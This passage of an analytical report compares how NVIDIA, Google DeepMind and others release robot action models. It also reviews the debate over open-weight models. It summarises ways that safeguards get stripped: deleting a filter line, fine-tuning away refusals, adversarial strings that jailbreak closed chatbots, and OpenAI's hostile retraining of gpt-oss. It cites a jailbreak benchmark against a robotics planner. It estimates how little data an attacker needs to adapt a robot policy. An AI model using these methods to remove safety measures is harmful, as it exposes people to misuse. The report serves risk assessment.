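Anyone who downloads the apple model gets a modified copy of N1.7 with rights that NVIDIA can't revoke over a guardrail. A company that disliked the conditions on the base model could start from the apple model instead. That would be awkward because NVIDIA distributes the apple model in ONNX, a format meant more for running models than for training them further. The base model is also a better starting point for most other jobs. But NVIDIA's use of different terms for such closely related weights suggests that it didn't choose the terms according to how dangerous each model is.

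The 2025 licence also has looser rules for sharing modified models than Google's Gemma terms, which require anyone who shares one to pass on Google's use restrictions. NVIDIA lets people who modify a model attach "additional or different license terms" to the new version, as long as they themselves comply with the licence. But another clause makes modified models subject to NVIDIA's conditions, so it is unclear whether the guardrail rule applies to anyone who then downloads one.

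### Functional safety and the factory floor

A short section on limitations in the N1 card described the model as "not tested or intended" for "mission critical applications that require functional safety". Anyone who used it that way did so at their "own risk and sole responsibility" and had to add the necessary guardrails. NVIDIA repeated the warning almost word for word on the safety page for N1.6.

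Functional safety is an engineering term for protective functions that must work reliably when needed, such as the circuit that cuts power to a robot arm when someone opens the gate of its enclosure. Engineers test these functions against formal standards and estimate how often they will fail. A learned policy that succeeds on most attempts at packing groceries falls far short of that assurance, so the warning is sensible.

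The N1 card also lists specific risks, all of them about performance. The model may do badly in "highly dynamic environments", and the card recommends collecting more data with moving obstacles and fine-tuning the model. A busy factory aisle is one such environment, and the moving obstacles there are often people. The other risks are difficulty fitting the model into a customer's environment and limited support for some robots.

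In its launch post for N1.7, NVIDIA (2026) described the model as "Factory-floor ready" and said that commercial licensing enabled "production deployments today" in material handling, packaging and inspection. It gave the licence, rather than a safety test, as the reason for this readiness.

The slogan and the earlier warning don't strictly contradict each other. A factory can use GR00T to control the robot's movements and separate, certified hardware to stop the arm when necessary, or it can put a fence around the robot. Many industrial robots already work this way, so their motion planners don't need to meet a functional-safety standard. A buyer who knows the field will understand that "factory-floor ready" assumes such safeguards, but a start-up with its first humanoid may not.

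The slogan is harder to reconcile with NVIDIA's own README for the same release, which offers early access for "experimentation, prototyping, and research use cases". The README lists "production deployment with commercial support", complete benchmarks and a fully validated set of features as coming only with general availability. The licence therefore allowed production deployment of N1.7 in April 2026, before NVIDIA had finished validating the software.

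NVIDIA comes closest to an answer in the N1.7 model card, which says that building the model into a larger system "requires additional testing using use-case-specific data". The card recommends the V-model, a method in which engineers pair each stage of design with a stage of tests. Users must also add guardrails and other safety mechanisms before deployment. This is good advice, but NVIDIA also asks developers to address misuse with "their internal model team", which many people who download a free robot model don't have.

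The advice would be more useful if the card described how the policy fails. An integrator who has to show that an arm won't strike anyone would want to know, for instance, how fast the arm moves when the model loses track of an object, or what it does when a hand appears in the camera image. The tests the card describes measure whether the robot completes a task, with software scoring the simulated attempts and observers in a laboratory judging the real ones. The resulting success rates don't show how the arm behaves in either situation.

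NVIDIA's newest tool for such assessments, Model Risk Bench, does not fill the gap. Announced on 1 December 2026, it is meant to help organisations evaluate a model's risks and decide how to respond. According to e-works, it covers cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias, which are mostly concerns about language models.

### GR00T 2

NVIDIA announced GR00T 2 on 9 November 2026 at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, Texas. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, called it an "open frontier world action model", though only the data was open at that point. According to 易, NVIDIA had already published 100,000 hours of first-person human video and planned to release the weights, code and instructions for adapting the model in December. Maldonado (2026), in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*, noted on 18 November that the weights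 still had no licence.

The GR00T 2 weights do not seem to have come out in the first week of December. Liu (2026) presented GR00T 2 on 7 December in *NVIDIA Open Models Invite Researchers to Break Ground Across Fields*, alongside a smaller navigation model, Alpamayo 2 Edge. The link for the navigation model goes to Hugging Face, where people can download it, but the GR00T 2 link goes to a research page. This is weak evidence, because a research page can also include a download link.

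Some companies already have the model. Docca reported that Nexuni was testing it on laundry, Foxconn was applying it to server manufacturing and Siemens was evaluating it for several industrial uses. Until the weights are public, GR00T 2 is in much the same position as Praxis-1 was before its November release. NVIDIA has not presented the delay as a safety measure.

The apple model suggests that the 2026 agreement is the most likely licence for GR00T 2, though NVIDIA could keep the older text or write a third. Under the 2026 agreement, everyone who downloads GR00T 2 would have irrevocable rights to a model that, by NVIDIA's figures, can learn a new task from five demonstrations. The agreement would not require them to keep a guardrail in place, but they would have to indemnify NVIDIA if the robot hurt someone.

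## The case for approved testers: Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind also wants outsiders to try its robot models, but it selects who can. On 24 June 2025 it announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA that runs on the robot's own computer, and asked interested developers to apply to its trusted tester programme. By then π0 had been online for more than four months, and anyone could download it without giving a name.

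Parada (2025), DeepMind's head of robotics, gave the official reason for restricting the model in one sentence of *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*. DeepMind was "initially releasing it to a select group of trusted testers" to gather feedback and learn more about the model's "usage and safety profile". Parada did not make the stronger argument that open weights are dangerous, or cite Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from AI.

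Physical Intelligence released π0 openly partly to learn the same kind of thing, but it hears only from users who choose to write. DeepMind can ask each tester what went wrong, and it can stop supplying new versions to anyone who behaves recklessly. However, restricting access probably narrows the range of experiments people try.

Parada also cited an internal review. DeepMind's Responsible Development & Innovation team studies the likely effects of the Gemini Robotics models and advises on reducing the risks. The Responsibility & Safety Council reviews these assessments and sends feedback to the developers. Parada did not say whether the council can block a release or whether it had asked for the tester programme. Both groups are part of the company that stands to profit from the models, so outsiders cannot check how rigorous the review is.

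### What testers receive

Approved testers get the model, a way to fine-tune it and a software kit. Anyone can install the kit, Google DeepMind's *Safari SDK*, from the public library of Python packages, but most of its functions work only for approved testers. The kit lets testers run the model on a robot or in simulation and record what the robot does. It also includes a framework for connecting the robot to a Gemini model that plans its actions.

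On-Device was the first of DeepMind's VLAs that outsiders could fine-tune, and they do it through Google. A tester records demonstrations of a new task (50 to 100 may be enough, according to DeepMind), uploads them to a data service, starts a training job from the command line and downloads the finished checkpoint. People who fine-tune π0 with openpi don't have to send their recordings to anyone.

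This helps DeepMind learn how testers use the model. A laboratory that wanted to train it to aim a paintball gun, for example, would have to send Google recordings of a robot aiming one. DeepMind sees much less after the download, because the model can run without a network connection. DeepMind then presumably depends on whatever logs and reports the testers send back.

The uploads are also commercially useful. DeepMind calls the upload and training tool "flywheel", a common business term for a loop in which customers' use of a product improves it. The tester agreement would determine whether DeepMind may train its own base models on testers' recordings, but DeepMind doesn't appear to have published the agreement.

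### A model that only outputs movements

On-Device takes in text, camera images and readings of the robot's own position, and outputs only numbers for the robot's next movements. It can't ask what the user meant or explain a refusal. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for the second version, this restricted output "inherently minimizes standard generative content risks". The model can't write abuse or instructions for a bomb, but the worry with a robot is what its arm does.

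In DeepMind's own set-up, other parts of the system address that worry. Parada wrote that the team covers semantic safety through the Live API, a hosted Google service that connects the robot to a Gemini model. Low-level controllers carry out the movements and handle physical safety. Testers have to assemble such safeguards themselves. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) recommends that they add both a reasoning model and low-level controllers designed for their particular robot, and the 2026 card adds "hardware-specific functional safety mechanisms" to the list.

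Press reports disagreed about how much safety is built into the model. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device* said that "multiple safety layers are built in" and that the system checks commands for hazards. CyberGuy's *New Google AI makes robots smarter without the cloud* reported that the model has no semantic safety built in. The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind introduces on-device Gemini AI model for robots* (2025) kept close to DeepMind's wording, describing the hosted service and the controllers as separate parts.

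The announcement and the model card support CyberGuy's account. Google filtered the training data for safety, which may have removed some dangerous examples, but it still recommends a second model to judge what is harmful. The Decoder's account fits the complete system DeepMind describes, which includes the other layers. Someone who installed On-Device alone would have no separate check on whether the instructions the robot follows are harmful. The same is true for someone who downloads π0.

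On-Device is meant to work offline, but the recommended Live API needs a connection, and so does the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2. A robot in a mine would lose its semantic check whenever it lost the signal. The tester could install another reasoning model on the robot or program it to stop when this happens, though stopping would defeat much of the purpose of an on-device model. Google's cards don't address this problem.

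The planner is also not a dependable check, even when the robot is online. In November 2026 DeepMind published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open test with hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. DeepMind had offered the planner, ER 2, to the public since July. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, ER 2 resisted 82 per cent of these attacks, while Gemini 4 Argon, a newer general model, resisted 99.5 per cent.

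DeepMind's terms account for this weakness. In the ER 2 model card, Google DeepMind forbids "safety-critical applications or work", including any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Yet it recommends models of this type as the semantic safety layer for On-Device. The two positions are compatible if the robot is already safe without the planner. But the planner may be the only precaution against hazards that a force limit can't prevent, such as handing peanuts to someone with an allergy.

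### Who can use which model

Google DeepMind has widened access since 2025, but only to its planning models. It opened the first, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, on 25 September 2025. Byrne and Xia (2025), in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, called it the first model in the family "to be made broadly available". Only approved users can still access the action models, including the most capable so far, Gemini Robotics 2.5, which went to robot partners in November 2026.

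| Current model | Output | Who can use it in December 2026 | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Text | Anyone, through Google's AI Studio and API; private preview on its enterprise platform | 30 July 2026 |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Movements | Trusted testers | 30 July 2026 |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Movements | Early-access partners | 30 July 2026 |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Movements | Google's robot partners | 10 November 2026 |

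All of these models are available to some outside users, but the public cannot download the weights of any of them. The categories of approved user probably overlap. On the day On-Device 2 came out, Parada announced it for "early-access partners" while the model card restricted it to "Trusted Testers".

Opening the planner also weakens the restriction on the action models. Byrne and Xia wrote that ER 1.5 can carry out a task by calling a VLA or any function a developer supplies. A developer without DeepMind's approval could therefore connect the planner to a downloaded π0 and have a complete system, though it might work less well than DeepMind's own pair. Google could still cut off access to the planner, which runs on its servers, but the developer would keep π0, the model that moves the robot.

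The published conditions for testers are little more than a notice beside the waitlist form. In it, Google DeepMind warns applicants that it hasn't tested its models on every make of robot, and that it is "your responsibility to use our models (and any equipment) safely and appropriately". NVIDIA demands much the same of people who download GR00T, so although DeepMind is more selective about its users, it doesn't publicly accept more of the responsibility than NVIDIA does.

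Approving testers gives DeepMind more control mainly because it can turn applicants away. It can reject an arms manufacturer, or decline to fine-tune the model on the manufacturer's data. Physical Intelligence gave up that choice when it released π0's weights. Axios' *Google looks to give AI its arms and legs* (2025) reports that when a reporter asked about military uses in March 2025, Google stressed that it was not building for that market. This is a stated intention rather than a published rule, so DeepMind could change it without telling anyone.

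Approval is a limited safeguard, because a tester who leaked a working copy of On-Device would make the model roughly as available as π0 already is. Protecting the weights depends on which testers Google DeepMind chooses and whatever contract they sign.

### Caution and commercial secrecy

A company that cared only about protecting its product could behave in much the same way. Some of DeepMind's competitors keep their weights private for stated reasons unrelated to misuse. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, stopped working with OpenAI in February 2025. Its founder, Brett Adcock, argued that a robot maker has to build its AI and hardware together and can't outsource either. His argument explains why Figure trains its own models better than it explains why it keeps the weights private, but a company that sees the model as part of the robot has little reason to give it to rival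 robot makers. Skild AI, in Pittsburgh, instead wants to supply one general-purpose "brain" for many companies' robots, which makes the model itself the product.

DeepMind's ambition is similar to Skild's. On its *Gemini Robotics* page, it offers "the intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". Its partners include Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots. If the weights were free, other robot makers could use that layer without dealing with Google.

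Google does not object to open weights in general. It publishes the weights of Gemma, the model family that both On-Device and π0 are built on, but withholds the weights produced by robot training. Safety and commercial interest would both favour this, because robot training makes the model able to make a robot hit someone and uses the recordings that competitors would find hardest to collect.

Physical Intelligence and Runway sell hosted access to their action models, which brings in money while keeping the weights secret. DeepMind could do the same with Gemini Robotics 2.5, but it has limited the model to partners. A wish to keep the weights secret doesn't explain this restriction on its own. DeepMind may be acting out of caution, or the model may not be ready for ordinary customers.

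The history of the first On-Device model supports the commercial explanation. DeepMind restricted it "initially", but almost eighteen months later doesn't appear to have opened it to anyone else. The model is now obsolete: in DeepMind's own tests on a robot arm called the SO101, it succeeded 6.7 per cent of the time, compared with 53.3 per cent for On-Device 2 with the same amount of practice data. If the restriction was meant to help DeepMind learn how people use the model and how safe it is, the company has had time to do so and could release the old version to everyone at little extra risk. A company would still have reason to restrict it if it regarded even an old model as valuable.

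DeepMind could answer that its action models have become more capable with each generation, so the testing has to start again. The first On-Device model controlled two arms, and a year later Gemini Robotics 2 could make a humanoid walk across a room. DeepMind evaluated On-Device 2 mainly on stationary two-armed robots and put the risks of mobile and whole-body robots outside that model's scope. This is a reasonable argument for restricting the newest models, but it would be more convincing if DeepMind had published the standard a model must meet before access widens. Without one, the company can extend the trial indefinitely.

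### What the public learns from the trials

If the programme is meant to learn about safety, it matters who sees the results. The On-Device 2 card came out thirteen months after the first testers were invited to apply. In it, DeepMind reports running safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) on specific robots. It lists collision rates, quality of motion and performance in unfamiliar conditions among its measures, but gives no figures for them. The card contains nothing about what testers found.

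Google's earlier card listed misuse as a risk, including "novel jailbreaking techniques for robotics foundation models", which is more than Physical Intelligence did when it released π0. The second card has no entry for misuse. The most powerful models have even less documentation. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index with entries up to 5 November 2026, has cards for ER 2 and On-Device 2 but none for the Gemini Robotics 2 action model, which controls whole humanoids.

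Partners' results do get published when they are good. In a trial with Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz on working car production lines in Hungary and Germany, an Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers. DeepMind reported a success rate of 96 per cent but, as 凤凰网 pointed out, did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or whether it kept pace with the line. A safety engineer would also want to know what happened in the failed attempts and whether anyone was nearby.

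DeepMind's best reply is that it publishes its tests even though it restricts its models. The ASIMOV benchmarks let anyone measure how well a model understands physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, tests for instance whether a model knows that a box may be too heavy to lift or that a child shouldn't be handed hot coffee. In July 2026 DeepMind added a technical report on safety and ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planner refuses to pass on unsafe commands and asks for human help when unsure. DeepMind has also published unflattering results, such as ER 2's 82 per cent, though only once it had a better model for comparison.

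These contributions are useful, and neither Physical Intelligence nor Runway published anything comparable with its weights. But the benchmarks mostly test the planner, which outsiders can already examine through the API. The tester programme was supposed to show how people use the action model and how it behaves on robots that DeepMind doesn't own, and the public still knows almost nothing about either. DeepMind could keep every weight private and still publish a summary of accidents, near misses and rejected uses, with the testers' names removed. Until it does, the programme may be making Google's own robots safer, but it does little for people who build robots on π0 or GR00T.

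## The arguments over open language models and what each assumes

Google DeepMind said it restricted its robot models to learn how people use them. The debate over language models has produced much stronger claims, including that open weights could help someone build a biological weapon. Most of the arguments on both sides were published by mid-2024, and they rest on assumptions about text models that may not hold for a model that controls a robot arm.

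### The case for restriction

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models they expected soon would be too risky to release openly, "at least initially", because they could help people make biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They accepted that open release had brought large net benefits for most software and AI, and thought the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable of the most extreme harms.

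Their first argument is that a release can't be undone. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but someone leaked them within about a week and they have been public ever since. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a safer version, but can't make anyone switch to it. Users may have a reason not to switch, because a safety update to an AI model often removes something it could do before, whereas ordinary software updates usually make a program work better.

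Users can also remove the safeguards. Anyone who has the weights can write their own code to run the model without the developer's filters. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, this meant deleting one line of code. Users can also fine-tune the model to stop it refusing requests. Seger and colleagues thought it was harder to teach a model a new dangerous skill, since that takes suitable data and some expertise.

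Once people run the model on their own computers, the developer can't see what they do with it. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can at least inspect the data those customers upload.

Finally, one release can help many attackers. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2 model, while anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. Open weights can also make closed models less safe. Researchers used two open models to generate strings of characters that made the models comply when added to a harmful request. The same strings worked on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

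The usual reply is that openness helps defenders more than attackers, as it often does with software. Seger and colleagues answered by citing an analysis by Shevlane and Dafoe. Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders because attackers would probably have found it anyway, and because a patch is easy to write, fixes the problem fully and reaches users automatically. Developers often can't fix a language model as easily or completely, or get the fix to everyone who has a copy. Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative because the balance will differ from model to model.

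They recommended that developers assess the risks before release, including what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning, and look for safer ways to get the benefits of openness, such as staged release and special access for auditors. DeepMind's tester programme resembles staged release.

### The case for openness

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a government study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, carried out the study, received 332 public comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. NTIA found that open weights reduce a few large companies' control of the market and let smaller organisations take part in AI research. They also let people use a model without sending data to anyone else, which matters to hospitals and banks.

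NTIA accepted that developers lose control of weights once they release them. The French company Mistral had published one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it.

But NTIA argued that the government should judge open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed models and other technology. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had turned this comparison into a step-by-step method earlier that year. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It told the government to collect and evaluate evidence, including how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones, and to be ready to act.

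In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict the open models then available. The agency admitted that this plan has a weakness, because evidence of a serious danger might appear only after someone has released a model that poses it. A restriction would then come too late for that model.

NTIA studied models that have "at least tens of billions of parameters" and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health and safety. π0 is far too small to count, but Praxis-1 is perhaps large enough. Still, NTIA did not have robots in mind. Its examples of threats are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models evading human control, and none of them involves a machine that moves.

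More than 200 companies and organisations, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and NVIDIA, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026. They argued that open weights spread access to AI, increase competition and save customers from depending on one supplier. They conceded that nobody can recall released weights, but held that closed models can also fail or be misused, in ways outsiders can't detect. They added that open models let many more people look for flaws, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

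Runway and Black Forest Labs also signed, bringing the number of signatories that develop open robot models to three. The letter mentions factories, hospitals and farms as places to use AI, but doesn't mention robots. Google's signature is consistent with its restrictions on Gemini Robotics, because the signatories ask governments not to restrict open weights but don't ask companies to release all of theirs.

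### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The claim that open models have added little harm needs measurements. OpenAI made some in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight language model. Developers had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, which is a poor guide to what it will do once somebody has retrained it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it.

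The researchers assumed an expert attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, which left its general abilities intact. They then trained one version on biology problems with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles with access to a command line and a browser.

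The biology version improved a lot, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every internal test but one, where it was one point ahead. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about three to five points above an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The hacking version barely improved. Every model scored zero at breaking into simulated computer networks unless given hints. Most of the hacking version's failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches, much more than from gaps in hacking knowledge.

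Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added only a small risk, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the comparison with rival open models was, if anything, unfavourable to gpt-oss, because the team gave only gpt-oss hostile training.

They also warned against relying on marginal risk alone. If each open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass the test while the total danger keeps growing. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach "High", the capability threshold at which OpenAI considers that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known threat.

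### Where the debate stands in late 2026

The hacking results are now out of date. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu could build complete, working cyberattacks on its own and had only weak safeguards. They judged that it significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, though defenders could use it too. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in the finding. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

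*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of the research group Epoch AI, compares open-weight models with closed ones and finds the lag stated in its title. NTIA had asked the government to track this kind of figure.

There are also reports of actual harm. In November a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party described break-ins at several large South Korean banks. According to public reports, the attacker had used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This doesn't prove that the attack would have failed without open weights, which would have to be shown to establish marginal risk. Still, it is much harder to claim in 2026 than in 2024 that open models have added little to cyberattacks.

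US policy has nevertheless stayed close to NTIA's position. In August the White House presented AI companies with a plan for testing the most capable models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan is voluntary and leaves out open models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026; roughly, "White House AI review excludes American open-weight models"), the exemption is for American models, and the government might still review them if their abilities jump. The exemption is odd because testing before release matters more for open models, since a company can switch off a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but not an open one.

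Governments test some open models. In July, the American and British institutes published a joint study of a Chinese one, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). The US government has not banned Chinese open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mixture of technical defences, limits on government purchasing and support for American competitors. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) notes that a complete ban would be nearly impossible to enforce on files people can download.

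A closed model is much easier to stop than an open one. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer worldwide. Both sides can cite this case, because it shows that a host keeps control of its model and that customers can lose access overnight through no fault of their own.

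The leading open-weight developers are now mostly Chinese. In *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, the European think tank CFG observed that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models dominate open-weight use worldwide, while the best American systems remain closed. Chinese developers have also become more restrictive. The House committees found that some of their new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and cited reports that Beijing had considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

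### What the arguments take for granted

A language model's output is information, and a host can recognise a harmful request, such as one for a nerve-agent recipe, by reading it. Regulating weights also raises a constitutional question in the United States, where it is unclear whether they count as speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). An action policy such as π0 outputs joint positions. The numbers that move a gripper towards a cup look much like those that move it towards a face, so a host would also need the camera images to spot misuse, and might still not understand the scene.

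Most harms from text need a further human step because the output is information. Someone with instructions for growing a virus still has to get the materials and do the laboratory work, and may fail or attract attention. Hacking is the main exception because an AI agent can carry out the commands it writes, which may be why the evidence of harm has grown fastest there. An action policy's output can move a robot without a person acting in between. The difficult human steps come earlier, when somebody has to get a robot, adapt the policy to it and bring it near the victim. It isn't obvious whether those steps are harder than the ones a would-be poisoner faces.

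An attacker can also run a thousand copies of a language model from another country at almost no cost. A thousand copies of π0 would need a thousand robots to do anything, and each robot can reach only what is next to it. This seems to limit the scale of an attack, unless the attacker can take over other people's robots.

The argument that fine-tuning removes a model's safety training assumes that the model had some. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, so Wallace and colleagues had refusal training to remove. π0 and GR00T N1.7 apparently had no such training, so an attacker may have nothing to remove from their weights. The remaining protections are in the planner, the low-level controller and the licence. How well these work after someone downloads the weights is a separate question.

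Once someone has copied the weights of a language model or a robot model, nobody can recall them. But a policy tuned for one robot may lose its value when that robot goes out of production, and a manufacturer or regulator can still recall the robot itself.

The arguments for openness also have assumptions. A student with a computer can test an open language model and expect other people to get much the same results, but testing π0 properly takes a robot arm, and the results may not hold for a different arm. Free weights help competition most when training the model is the main expense, but a robotics company also has to pay for hardware and recordings. Local control may be worth more in robotics than in text, since robots carry cameras into homes and can't always wait for a server, but it means the developer can't install a fix when the robot starts doing something dangerous.

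| Argument | What it assumes about language models | Open question for robots |
|---|---|---|
| **For restriction** | | |
| Release can't be undone | A copy runs on any suitable computer and stays useful | How long does a downloaded policy stay useful, and who could recall the robots that run it? |
| Users can remove the safety training | The weights contain refusals | If a policy never learned to refuse, which other protections survive the download? |
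| The developer can't monitor use | A host could recognise misuse by reading the text | Could a host recognise it from camera images and joint commands? |
| One release helps many attackers | Copies cost little and can act from anywhere | How many suitable robots could attackers buy or take over? |
| Open weights expose flaws in closed models | The same attack works on several models | Does an attack on an open policy also work on a closed one in a different robot? |
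| **For openness** | | |
| Outsiders can find flaws | Anyone with enough computing power can repeat a test | Which safety studies need the weights, and which need the robot? |
| Defenders need equally capable models | The same skills help to find weaknesses and fix them | Does having the policy help anyone protect people from a robot? |
| Access widens and competition grows | Training the model is the main expense | How much do free weights help when hardware and data still cost money? |
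| Users keep their data and don't depend on a supplier | Users can manage the model safely without its developer | Who fixes a dangerous fault, and who pays if the robot injures someone? |
| Open models reduce dependence on foreign suppliers | Customers can replace one model with another | Can a company change the policy without changing the robot? |
| Open models have added little harm so far | People could get the information elsewhere, and harm takes further human steps | What does a policy add to what a person could do by hand, by remote control or with a drone? |
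| Developers can test for danger before release | Their thresholds cover the harms that matter | Does any developer's threshold cover physical action? |

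## What a downloaded robot policy adds for someone who intends harm

Someone who wants to hurt a person with a machine can already steer one by remote control, program it to repeat a fixed movement or buy a drone. Publishing π0 or Praxis-1 adds to the danger only if the policy allows harm that these methods don't, or makes harm easier. NTIA recommended this standard, called marginal risk, for open language models. For robots, marginal risk depends mostly on how well a policy works without a human operator.

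### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted their method from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, both technical and legal.
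4. Look for evidence that open models add risk, compared with older technology or with closed models.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

The team applied the method to two kinds of misuse. It judged the added risk from hacking to be low, because hackers had long used automated tools to find flaws in software, defenders used the same tools, and the team knew of no case in which an attacker had succeeded with an open model. For sexual images of people who had not consented, the team considered the added risk considerable. Photoshop had existed for decades, but open image models let people without any skill produce pictures of a specific person, and there were already known victims.

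The finding of low marginal risk for hacking was out of date by late 2026, when an open model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Such findings should therefore state when they were made. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their method doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and that it can't cover kinds of misuse nobody has thought of. The second limit matters more for robot policies because few people outside laboratories have used them.

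### Remote control, scripts and drones

The simplest threat is one person with one robot who wants to harm someone nearby. For this person, a downloaded policy is unlikely to work better than remote control. A human operator understands the scene through the cameras and can correct a mistake immediately, which current policies do badly. Anyone who can demonstrate an action to a policy by operating the robot can already make the robot perform it, so the policy adds almost nothing if the action only has to happen once.

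Scripted machines don't need an operator. Factory arms have repeated fixed movements for decades, but a simple script fails if someone moves the object it was meant to pick up. An action policy adds the ability to adjust to such changes.

A commercial drone is more useful than a robot arm or a humanoid to someone who wants to cause harm at a distance. The drone can cross a fence or a river and fly to a set location without a pilot, while an arm usually stays on its bench and a humanoid has to walk there and get through any doors on the way. A policy that has learned to fold towels doesn't make a drone more dangerous, and the military use of open drone software has a separate history.

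A downloaded policy might therefore help with only a fairly narrow range of harms, those that require something like hands, in a place where objects move around, with no person controlling the robot at the time. The last condition deserves the most attention because operating without a human controller would let one person run several robots at once.

### What it takes to teach a new task

An attacker would also have to adapt the policy, because no developer publishes a checkpoint tuned for hurting people. The work this takes has fallen quickly. When Physical Intelligence released π0 in February 2025, it reported that 1 to 20 hours of recordings had been enough to fine-tune the model for a variety of tasks. Four months later, Google DeepMind reported that 50 to 100 demonstrations were enough for Gemini Robotics On-Device. After this fine-tuning, the model succeeded about 68 per cent of the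 time on seven tasks, such as zipping up a lunch box and pouring salad dressing, according to a chart that Parada published.

In November 2026, NVIDIA reported a test of GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had not performed before. The model succeeded 40 per cent of the time with no demonstrations, 71 per cent with one per task and 95 per cent with five.

Suppose a café wants a robot arm to put clean mugs on a rack. An employee guides the arm through the job five times, which takes less than three minutes in total by NVIDIA's figures. Fine-tuning then takes about 30 minutes on a single RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. If the job is as easy as the average task in NVIDIA's tests, the arm will put away 38 of 40 mugs correctly.

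At 36 seconds per demonstration, On-Device would need 30 to 60 minutes of recordings for the same job, and π0 would need between 100 and 2,000 demonstrations. The comparison is rough because each developer chose its own tasks, and folding laundry is harder than moving a mug. GR00T 2 may also need more data on an unfamiliar robot. 易 noted that when the model learns a skill from people or other robots, it still needs some general movement data for the new robot.

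The need for demonstrations and computing power won't stop a determined person for long. For now, the simpler obstacle is that the GR00T 2 weights don't appear to be public, so an attacker would have to adapt an older or weaker policy.

The reduced need for data also matters less for a single attack than it seems to. The café saves money because the arm repeats the job thousands of times without the employee. Someone planning one attack gains nothing from that repetition.

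### How often open policies fail

RoboLab-120 has 120 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a particular object in a bin, and developers run each task ten times. Runway reports that Praxis-1 succeeds in 46.2 per cent of these 1,200 attempts, compared with 42.9 per cent for FLUX 3 Action and 28.0 per cent for π0.5. If each attempt is independent, Praxis-1 will complete three tasks in a row about one time in ten.

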